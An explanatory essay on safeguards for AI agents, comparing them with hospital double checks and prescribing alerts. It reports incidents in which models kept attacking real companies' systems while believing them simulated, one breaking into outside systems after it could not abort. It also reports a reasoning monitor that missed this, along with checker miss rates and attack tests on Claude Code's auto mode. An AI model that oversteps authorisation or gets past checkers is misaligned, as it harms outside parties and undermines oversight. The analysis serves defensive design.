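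The models saw plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a complete replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued.

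The models' mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise doesn't fully explain this behaviour. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to that belief and to operational failures, but it withdrew that explanation after further tests. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real-world setting clearer, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task and the behaviour as reckless.

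Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's premise that the systems were simulated. A gate that tests a premise should therefore be given the evidence, such as the address a call would reach, but not the agent's interpretation of it. The separate copies that judged the evidence more accurately give some support to this design, although Anthropic used them to analyse the incidents, not as a gate.

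### Comparing sources and testing limits

An agent that suspects an order is wrong can check it against a second source. For the chairs, it could compare the purchase order with the office manager's original request. In San Francisco, the pharmacist had asked for 160 mg and the resulting order was for 6,160 mg, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that safeguards flag any statement that conflicts with another source and require the agent to state its uncertainty when sources disagree. They would apply these checks when an agent writes an entry or reports a task complete, because every serious error in their study arose at those points rather than while the agent was searching for information.

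Comparing two sources can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. A designer can rank the sources in advance, for instance by trusting the department's own report over an outside letter. But one of the radiology cases contained a correct outside report that the agent was supposed to adopt, so a fixed ranking will sometimes choose the wrong source.

If there is no second source, the agent can check whether the order is within plausible limits. The dose alerts in San Francisco did identify the overdose this way. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes ordering software for children that makes such an alert harder to dismiss. If a dose is outside the permitted range, the prescriber has to type the same value again before the order can proceed. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a prescriber can have a good reason for exceeding the limit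 and still mistype the dose. They believed retyping struck a reasonable balance between safety and annoyance.

Retyping might not have prevented the San Francisco overdose, because the doctor meant to enter 160 and would presumably have typed 160 again. If the software had asked for the total dose, the doctor would have had to type 6,160 mg, which nobody intended. Similarly, the limit on an agent's tool call should apply to what the call will do, such as the total payment after the software has converted currencies and multiplied by quantity, and any warning should display that figure.

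Limits catch only errors that put an amount outside the usual range. They would miss a mistaken order for 40 chairs at a company that often buys 50, or an order that names the left lung instead of the right. Tighter limits would catch more mistakes but would also stop more correct orders that happen to be unusual.

### When agents ask, and when they ask too much

Asking the person who gave the order can answer questions that the records leave open. The nurse in San Francisco considered asking a colleague, but the best person to ask was the doctor, who knew the intended dose. Asking "Do you want this patient to take 38½ tablets at once?" would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, while "Is this order correct?" might have gotten a quick yes.

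In the radiology study, deciding when to ask a clarifying question was part of the task. For each case, the reference answers specified whether a question was required, permitted or unnecessary. The agents could address a question to the radiologist, the referring doctor or the administrative staff. They were instructed to file a concrete question rather than just announce one.

Even so, agents often failed to ask. Of the serious violations, 26% were unsupported completions, which include reporting a task as finished when it still needed a question. In the blood clot case, there was no record that anyone had told the patient's doctors. GLM-5.3 left out the required question about this when it had only permissions, but with both safeguards it asked after a rule blocked its first entry. This is a single example, but it suggests that a block can prompt an agent to reconsider what it doesn't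 know.

An agent can also ask a question because a gate has repeatedly blocked it. In the collapsed-lung case, the gate needlessly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then sent a question and finished without a serious error. Counting only errors would make this a success, even though the agent never saved the summary it was supposed to write.

The study's measure of task success guards against this to some extent, because an unnecessary referral to a person counts as a failure. If the safeguards had made agents ask about everything, task success should have fallen, but it did not. A drop in other errors could still have hidden a small increase in needless questions.

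Asking about every case would also have led to many unnecessary questions. With permissions only, no agent made a serious error in 21 of the 48 cases, while all six agents made a serious error in three others. Questions would be most useful in cases like those three, but the agents that made the errors had mostly accepted the false statement as true. An agent's own doubt is therefore a poor trigger for questions by itself. A disagreement between two documents or a value outside its limits is a better trigger, because software can detect either even when the agent is confident.

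An agent can ask about an order only if someone is there to answer and it can wait for the reply. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without human involvement, and one broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent that may be working from a false premise needs a way to stop that doesn't count as failing the task.

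### Whether questioning an order overrides the user

A user may object that an agent that questions orders is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The user often knows things the agent does not. The nurse's guess about a research programme was wrong, but such programmes exist, and some patients do need unusual doses. Two in three of the safeguards' objections in the radiology study were mistaken, which also gives the user reason to be sceptical. And an agent allowed to doubt its instructions could reason its way to a convenient conclusion, as Claude Mythos 5 did about the evidence in front of it.

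The objection is strongest against an agent that changes an order without asking. If the agent cuts 40 chairs to 14 because 40 seems too many, it makes a decision that belongs to the employee. Asking whether 40 is correct would leave that decision with the employee.

Obeying an order literally can also defeat the user's judgement. The doctor in San Francisco had decided on 160 mg, so everyone who carried out the order as it appeared on the screen went against that decision. Questioning the order would have restored the intended dose. This argument for checking works for slips, where the order differs from what the person intended. It is weaker when the person meant what they wrote and the agent disagrees.

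An agent can effectively block an order by questioning it repeatedly. An employee who has to justify the same order for 40 chairs three times may give up or order them some other way. A reasonable rule is for the agent to ask once, state the specific discrepancy, and accept the answer if the decision is the user's to make.

An employee can confirm how many chairs to buy, but a user who asks an agent to probe another company's systems cannot consent on that company's behalf. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. If an action affects someone outside the conversation, the agent needs evidence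 of that party's permission, and the user's assurance that the target is a simulation isn't evidence of that permission.

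## Adding a second checker: when two checks are better than one

The nurse in San Francisco considered asking a colleague and decided against it, a choice that a compulsory double check removes. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s. They borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, where a spare part covers for one that fails, but nobody had tested whether it works for nurses. Johanna Westbrook, who directs a research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, has since led two detailed studies of whether it does, and she wants hospitals to end compulsory double checks.

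### Double checks on hospital wards

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), which Westbrook co-wrote, reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. Six studies measured only how often nurses did the required check. Just three reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

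The largest trial in the review alternated single and double checks on geriatric wards over 129,234 doses. Recorded errors were 3.0 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.1 with double checks. Researchers estimated that single checks would save 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses on such a ward, so double checks took about 20 extra hours for each recorded error they avoided. The true figure was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on incident reports, which miss many errors.

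Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient. The researchers planted a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught the dose error, compared with 9% in the single-check group. All of the double-check pairs caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs. However, the double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave a sedative, so the drug may explain some of the difference. The second nurse also sometimes wrongly reassured a colleague who had noticed a problem.

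Koyama and colleagues count this trial as showing no association, because its result for the dose error was not statistically significant. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* counts it as favourable. The trial had so few pairs that its result is consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. ISMP overstates the evidence when it says that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double checks. In one of them, at 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks.

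In Westbrook's first study, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. Policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, and a flow chart explained how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 1.0% of those 3,563 doses and a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses follow or skip the procedure, likewise warns that a documented check may not have been independent.

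Double-checking made no measurable difference to the error rate where it was compulsory. Observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. The interval is wide because only 231 doses went without a full check, so a useful benefit remains possible. The study also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses hardly ever did them.

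For another 1,577 doses, the check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The checked doses had fewer errors than the unchecked ones (29 per 100, compared with 37; odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Perhaps nurses get a more careful check when they ask for help with a specific doubt than when they just need a signature.

The difference could also reflect selection. Nurses were more likely to choose a double check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose properly. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they couldn't measure how careful each nurse was. Selection could also hide a benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more checks, and they may have done so mainly for difficult doses.

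*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a children's intensive care unit in Michigan that dropped its requirement for a second check on high-risk drugs. Previously, when a nurse scanned one of these drugs, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took between 2 and 32 minutes, and 7.5 on average. The hospital had already run at least four projects to improve compliance, but errors had not changed appreciably.

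In the first year of single checks, the reported error rate for these drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. The team's later analysis covered 37,968 doses over 40 months and found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. However, reported errors are a poor measure of harm avoided, and removing the second nurse also removes someone who might have reported an error. The change did not apply to chemotherapy or intravenous nutrition.

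### A trial of independent double checks

Nurses on the wards rarely checked independently, so Westbrook's team set up a simulation in which they had to. The trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, with two nurses in each of 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair gave sets of drugs with single checks and with independent double checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to catch a planted error.

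| Nurses | Caught by single checks | Caught by independent double checks | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Double-checking caught more errors overall, but only experienced nurses benefited. It also took about five minutes longer per set of drugs (2.1 to 7.8 minutes). Less experienced nurses did better than experienced ones when checking alone, so they had less to gain from a partner.

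The team also looked for social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. It compared how many errors nurses caught when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. The effect was larger among less experienced nurses, whose detection was 26% higher when they checked alone.

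Each nurse can catch fewer errors in a pair than alone while the pair catches more overall, because either nurse can stop the dose. Suppose a nurse catches 66 of 100 errors alone but only 60 as the first checker in a pair. If the second nurse catches just 7 of the remaining 40, the pair catches more than the first nurse would alone. Westbrook's article gives the 10% decline but not the overall gain from 66.3% to 77.7%, so a reader could easily conclude that pairs catch fewer errors.

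For the less experienced nurses, the second check did not make up for the first checker catching fewer errors. If they caught 73% of errors alone, a rate 26% higher than as first checkers in a pair, the first checkers caught only about 58%. The second nurse raised this to 67%, which was still no better than one nurse working alone.

### The chance that both checkers miss an error

The benefit of a second checker depends on how often both miss the same error. Let m1 and m2 be the two checkers' miss rates, and give each checker a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the share of errors that both let through. That average equals the product of the separate averages, m1·m2, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with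 probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)). Therefore:

Chance that both miss = m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If the miss rates are equal and ρ is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

In the trial, single checks missed 33.7% of errors. Two independent checkers with that miss rate would both miss 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), so together they would catch 88.6%. The real pairs caught 77.7%. A correlation of about 0.49 between the two nurses' misses would explain the shortfall. Reduced effort could also explain it without any correlation, if each nurse in a pair caught only 53% of errors instead of 66%. Both could contribute, for example if each nurse caught a tenth fewer errors than when working alone and their misses had a correlation of about 0.25.

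These figures are only illustrative because they treat all nurses and all errors as alike. The trial did not estimate a correlation. Two nurses are likely to miss some of the same errors even if both try hard and never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured effort more directly. In two laboratory experiments, volunteers searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, one after the other. The second person spent much less time searching when the first person's marks were visible, but Cymek found no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so even a weakened second check had some value.

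Cymek also describes an earlier experiment on proofreading. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this didn't happen after a less reliable colleague. A person who reviews the work of a very good agent may do the same.

### Whether hospitals should require double checks

ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* recommends independent double checks only for selected high-risk drugs, tasks and patients, and advises hospitals to first consider stronger measures such as barcode scanning. It says these checks can detect up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

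That figure comes from studies of pharmacy work and is a poor guide to bedside checks. ISMP's table also lists detection rates of 58% in anaesthesia and 33% for the dose error in Douglass's trial. In Westbrook's trial, adding a second nurse reduced the share of errors missed from 33.7% to 22.3%, so the second nurse caught about a third of the errors that a single check would have missed.

ISMP argues that a second person is more likely to catch some errors than others. If one nurse makes a slip in a calculation, another who starts afresh is unlikely to make the same one, but both may misread a confusing label. Priming can also lead the second nurse to repeat the first one's slip. If a nurse holds up a syringe and says it contains 5 units of insulin, the colleague expects to see 5 units and may miss a wrong dose.

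Hospitals can get more from a second check by choosing what it covers. ISMP gives the example of a chemotherapy order for which several people recalculate the patient's body surface area, but nobody confirms that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Checking the date would be more useful than another calculation. Specific instructions help too. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses doing the second check caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that told them to verify the patient's identifiers.

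Westbrook would end the mandate and let nurses decide when a dose needs a second check, largely because of the time checks take and the difficulty of making them independent. In the Sydney study, the average check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital, not counting the time spent looking for that nurse. Nurses could spend those hours monitoring patients, and waiting for a second nurse can delay antibiotics or pain relief. Independent checks may not be a realistic remedy, because nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they couldn't do them on a busy ward.

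Neither side wants a double check for every drug, and both think priming undermines the check. They disagree about whether a hospital should still require double checks for a short list of drugs. Westbrook's ward study shows that a broad mandate can produce thousands of primed checks with little benefit. It doesn't show that a short list would fail, and the trial suggests that experienced nurses who check independently would catch more errors. But ISMP has yet to show that hospitals can get nurses to check independently in ordinary work.

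Leaving the choice to the nurse has its own weakness, because a nurse who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a British study of a compromise. Single checks will become the default in six services at three hospital trusts, but new and temporary staff will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which one nurse prepares and checks the drug alone but discusses a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague. The study has no control group and is meant to show whether the change is workable before a full trial.

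### What Claude Code's checker sees

Independence is easier to arrange for a checker model than for a nurse, because the designer decides exactly what the model reads. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces most approval prompts with a checker model made independent in this way.

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files, use other read-only tools, and edit files inside the project without a check. Most other calls go to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and calls that launch other agents. Users can exempt particular commands, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the checker.

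The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages, which could sway the checker, and tool outputs, which could contain an attacker's instructions. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the checker never receives the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to go there.

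Anthropic also varied what the checker could see. When the checker read the agent's messages and the tool outputs as well, it did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Removing information also limits what the checker can verify. If the agent proposes to delete job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

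A second check can make a gate stricter or more lenient, depending on whether one check can block an action alone or both must agree. Either of two nurses can stop a dose, so adding the second reduces misses and increases false alarms. In auto mode, by contrast, the software blocks a call only if both the quick filter and the slower stage flag it. The slower stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the filter had caught. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the two stages together had a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate.

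When the software blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If nobody is there to ask, the software ends the session.

Anthropic later gave the checker some of the missing facts: whether code is about to go to a public or private repository, and whether a command could discard unsaved work (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then tested the checker on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The added facts come from the software, so the checker receives them without the agent's interpretation.

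The same announcement includes a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, of attacks using planted instructions. None of the 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no checker, so the test could show little about what the checker added. It mainly shows that the agents themselves resisted attacks tuned against an older model.

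Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, after finding that the mode's checker stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

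### Models that review their own actions

Instead of adding a separate checker, a designer could ask the agent whether its own action is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models on tasks that included fixing code and handling email. The models rated the same action both in a new conversation, where it was part of the user's message, and in settings where it appeared as something they had just done.

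Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. On one set of code fixes, the model's ratings ranked a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time when given in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when given in the same response as the fix. In another setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

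Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect, so the layout of the conversation seems to matter more than what the model is told about who wrote the action. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, but moving the review to a new conversation did. Auto mode's separate checker has this advantage.

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when the action came from another model or a person. A developer who tests self-review on a stored set of other models' mistakes could therefore overestimate how well an agent will catch its own.

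### When two models make the same mistake

A new conversation removes the agent's influence on the checker, but it doesn't give the checker different knowledge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same errors. The judges chose the better of two responses, and their choices were compared with trusted answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. The formula for two checkers gives a similar increase. If each checker is wrong on 8% of questions, both would be wrong on 0.6% if their errors were independent, but on 4.8% with a correlation of 0.56.

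Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). But an earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors overlapped more among models from the same developer, so the benefit may depend on the models and the task. It also found more overlap among more accurate models, which fits the high correlation between the six leading models.

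Even a different type of AI judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include similar training and criteria that left some conventions unstated. Unstated conventions would be like a confusing drug label, which can mislead any number of careful readers. A better checker may not solve that problem, just as a more capable one didn't measurably reduce errors in the radiology study.

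Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. Combining the two groups added more independent information but did not always improve decisions. On the first set of questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. On a second set, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

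These correlations give a rough idea of how much a second checker might help when the first misses 17% of wrong actions, as Anthropic's did. The table assumes that either checker can block a call on its own.

| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Wrong actions that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17% |
| Equally good, with independent errors | 17% | 0 | 2.9% |
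| Equally good, with shared errors | 17% | 0.56 | 10.8% |
| Weaker, with mostly different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 7.0% |

The weaker model adds more than the stronger one because it makes different mistakes. The numbers are only illustrative, since Hossain and colleagues measured errors in comparing responses, and errors in checking tool calls may overlap more or less.

The table also leaves out false alarms. A weak model that wrongly objected to a third of correct calls would make the gate unusable if each objection blocked the call. The designer could instead send its objections to a slower, more capable check, as auto mode does with its quick filter. Some misses would then return, because the slower check would sometimes overrule a correct objection.

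Having the second checker answer a different question can avoid much of this trade-off. For example, if one model judges whether a customer asked for a refund, a fixed rule that checks whether the shop has already paid it may help more than a second model reading the same conversation.

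## Why people stop reading approval prompts

Many gates leave the final decision to a person. In San Francisco, the ordering software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist about the overdose, and both dismissed the warning. Hospitals have counted such dismissals for more than twenty years, far longer than anyone has counted clicks on an agent's approval prompts.

### How prescribing alerts fire

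A prescribing alert compares a new order with something in the patient's record, such as another drug, a kidney test or an allergy. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed teaching hospital in Alabama. The hospital's software looks for three kinds of match. In a definite match, the ordered drug is itself on the patient's allergy list. In a probable match, the two drugs belong to the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In a possible match, the classes differ but the drug database puts both drugs in one allergen group, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Any match stops the order until the prescriber changes it or overrides the alert and picks a reason from a list.

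In 2023, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts for 9,111 patients. Only 9.7% of the alerts were definite matches. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Opioids set off more than half of the alerts. Many of the recorded reactions were not allergic. Nausea, which opioids commonly cause, made up 16% of them.

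Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. They assume that patients who had received a drug before had tolerated it, and they did not check the records for reactions, so the share that the hospital could safely suppress may be lower.

Even a hospital that knows which alerts are useless may be unable to remove them. *Challenges to reduce alert burden using current decision support infrastructure* (Colicchio, El Halta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to suppress such alerts in two commercial record systems. The standard interface let the team add its own alerts but not silence the vendor's. According to AHRQ PSNet, vendors hesitate to remove warnings because they fear liability if a patient is then harmed. A company that makes agents has a similar incentive, since an extra prompt has little downside for the company and passes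 the decision to the user.

### One dangerous order in a thousand

Even a good alert is usually wrong when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose that one medication order in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alert catches 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 orders, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 2% of its 5,085 warnings would be right, so doctors would see about 55 false alarms for each real one.

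If p is the share of orders that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

Share of warnings that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

| Dangerous orders | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

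Cutting false alarms by 90% makes an alert about eight times as likely to be correct, the same gain as if dangerous orders were ten times as common. Catching every dangerous order would barely raise that likelihood.

The last row describes an approval prompt that appears before every command of a certain type, even when the software has detected no problem. It therefore stops every safe command of that type as well as every dangerous one. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves them all without reading is right 999 times. A user who reads each one carefully does much more work for nearly the same results, and ordinary experience gives neither user much reason to change.

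Reviewers of real alerts have found that the share that is clinically relevant is not far from the invented figures. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) reports that a hospital's software raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders. Researchers checked 382 of the alerts against medical records and found that 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share across all alerts was probably higher.

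### What an override rate shows

A perfectly careful doctor would override 98% of the warnings in the table's first row, so neither the Alabama rate of 98.9% nor similar rates elsewhere prove that anyone was careless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the software raised more than three alerts per drug ordered.

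HarmoniMD, a hospital software vendor, cites a 2025 analysis of 196,225 alerts at an academic medical centre, where clinicians overrode 93.5%. The figure is second-hand and may come from the same hospital as the Alabama figure, because both analyses cover alerts from 2023 and report a 98.9% override rate for allergy alerts.

Judging whether an override was reasonable requires reading the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies that did this. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

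Doctors can override one kind of alert more often than another and still make fewer bad decisions about it. In one of the 23 studies, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers agreed with 89% of those overrides. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), doctors overrode 78% of alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys, but reviewers agreed with 29% of the 289 overrides they examined. If the reviewed cases were typical, reviewers would have disagreed with the override for about 10% of all dose alerts and 55% of all kidney alerts. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would have tried to fix the dose alerts first.

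The kidney study also contains a pattern that looks like alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more warnings. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. But overriding could instead be the cause of the extra alerts, because a doctor who accepts an alert and changes the drug may not see that alert again, while one who overrides it can see it at every renewal.

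*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that fatigue is a likelier explanation when people override every kind of alert at a similar rate. This happened in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. They overrode 98.7% of exact matches. Some doctors there told the researchers that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

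Rates that vary this little suggest that the content of the warning had little influence on the response. They aren't conclusive, because a doctor who knows the patient took the drug safely last month can reasonably ignore even an alarming entry in the allergy list.

Alerts that people mostly override can still do some good. The Alabama prescribers accepted 1,074 allergy alerts in the year, or about three a day. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety evidence, finds moderately strong evidence that ordering software with such alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm. These benefits can't be attributed to the alerts alone, because the software does other things too.

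### Repetition and workload

People might override more alerts because they are busy, receive too many alerts at once, or have seen the same alert before. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

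With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder (rate ratio 0.70, confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). If the effect is constant, a clinician who receives five reminders in a visit accepts about half as large a share of them as one who receives three.

Repetition had a separate effect. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance of acceptance (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95), after adjustment for the number of reminders per visit.

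Workload, measured as visits per year, made no detectable difference. For every 100 extra visits, the rate ratio was 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02). This measure is crude because a clinician with few visits can still have a rushed afternoon, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. But the result counts against the idea that people override alerts simply because they have too many patients.

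Ancker and colleagues also looked for gradual wear, in which people respond to a new reminder at first and then lose interest. Only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance fell after an early peak for one of them, a flu vaccine reminder that probably became less useful as patients got the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out gradual wear. In an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research did wear off, falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

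Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode it 99.9% of the time when it came back for the same patient. A simpler explanation than fatigue is that they had already made their decision. Repeating that decision is consistent, but people also learn from the repeated alerts that the next one will probably contain nothing new.

No one changed the number of alerts in these comparisons between clinicians, so unmeasured differences in patients could explain part of the effect. If the pattern carries over to agents, giving a programmer fewer projects would do little to improve approvals. It would help more to reduce the number of prompts per task and the share that repeat a question the programmer has already answered, such as whether the agent may run the same test command.

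### Recognising an alert without reading it

Override rates and response times show what people did with an alert but not what they thought about it. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. One compared dealing with alerts to "whack-a-mole". Many said they recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout, or expected it before it appeared, and cancelled it without reading the rest.

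Many of these doctors did not find alerts tiring when they handled them this way. Those who complained of effort were often trying to read and interpret the alert properly. Asking staff whether alerts tire them could therefore miss those who no longer read them.

A quick dismissal can also follow a useful alert. Some doctors said a glance was enough to make them consider the risk before they carried on. In an override log, this looks the same as dismissing the alert automatically.

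Several doctors had started reading alerts again after changing roles or making a mistake, but they tended to stop again. The interviews covered only 20 volunteers, so they can't show how common any of this is. Interviewees did describe gradual desensitisation, which Ancker and colleagues looked for and mostly didn't find. One possible reason is that a doctor who stops reading alerts may keep giving the same answers, which would leave acceptance rates unchanged.

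Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents put their users in a worse position. The person approving the agent's actions usually also wants the task finished. Judging an action may require knowing the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what it found, and these details arrive faster than anyone can follow. People also find it hard to switch mid-task from quick, routine decisions to careful analysis. This position paper draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it explains why approval might fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

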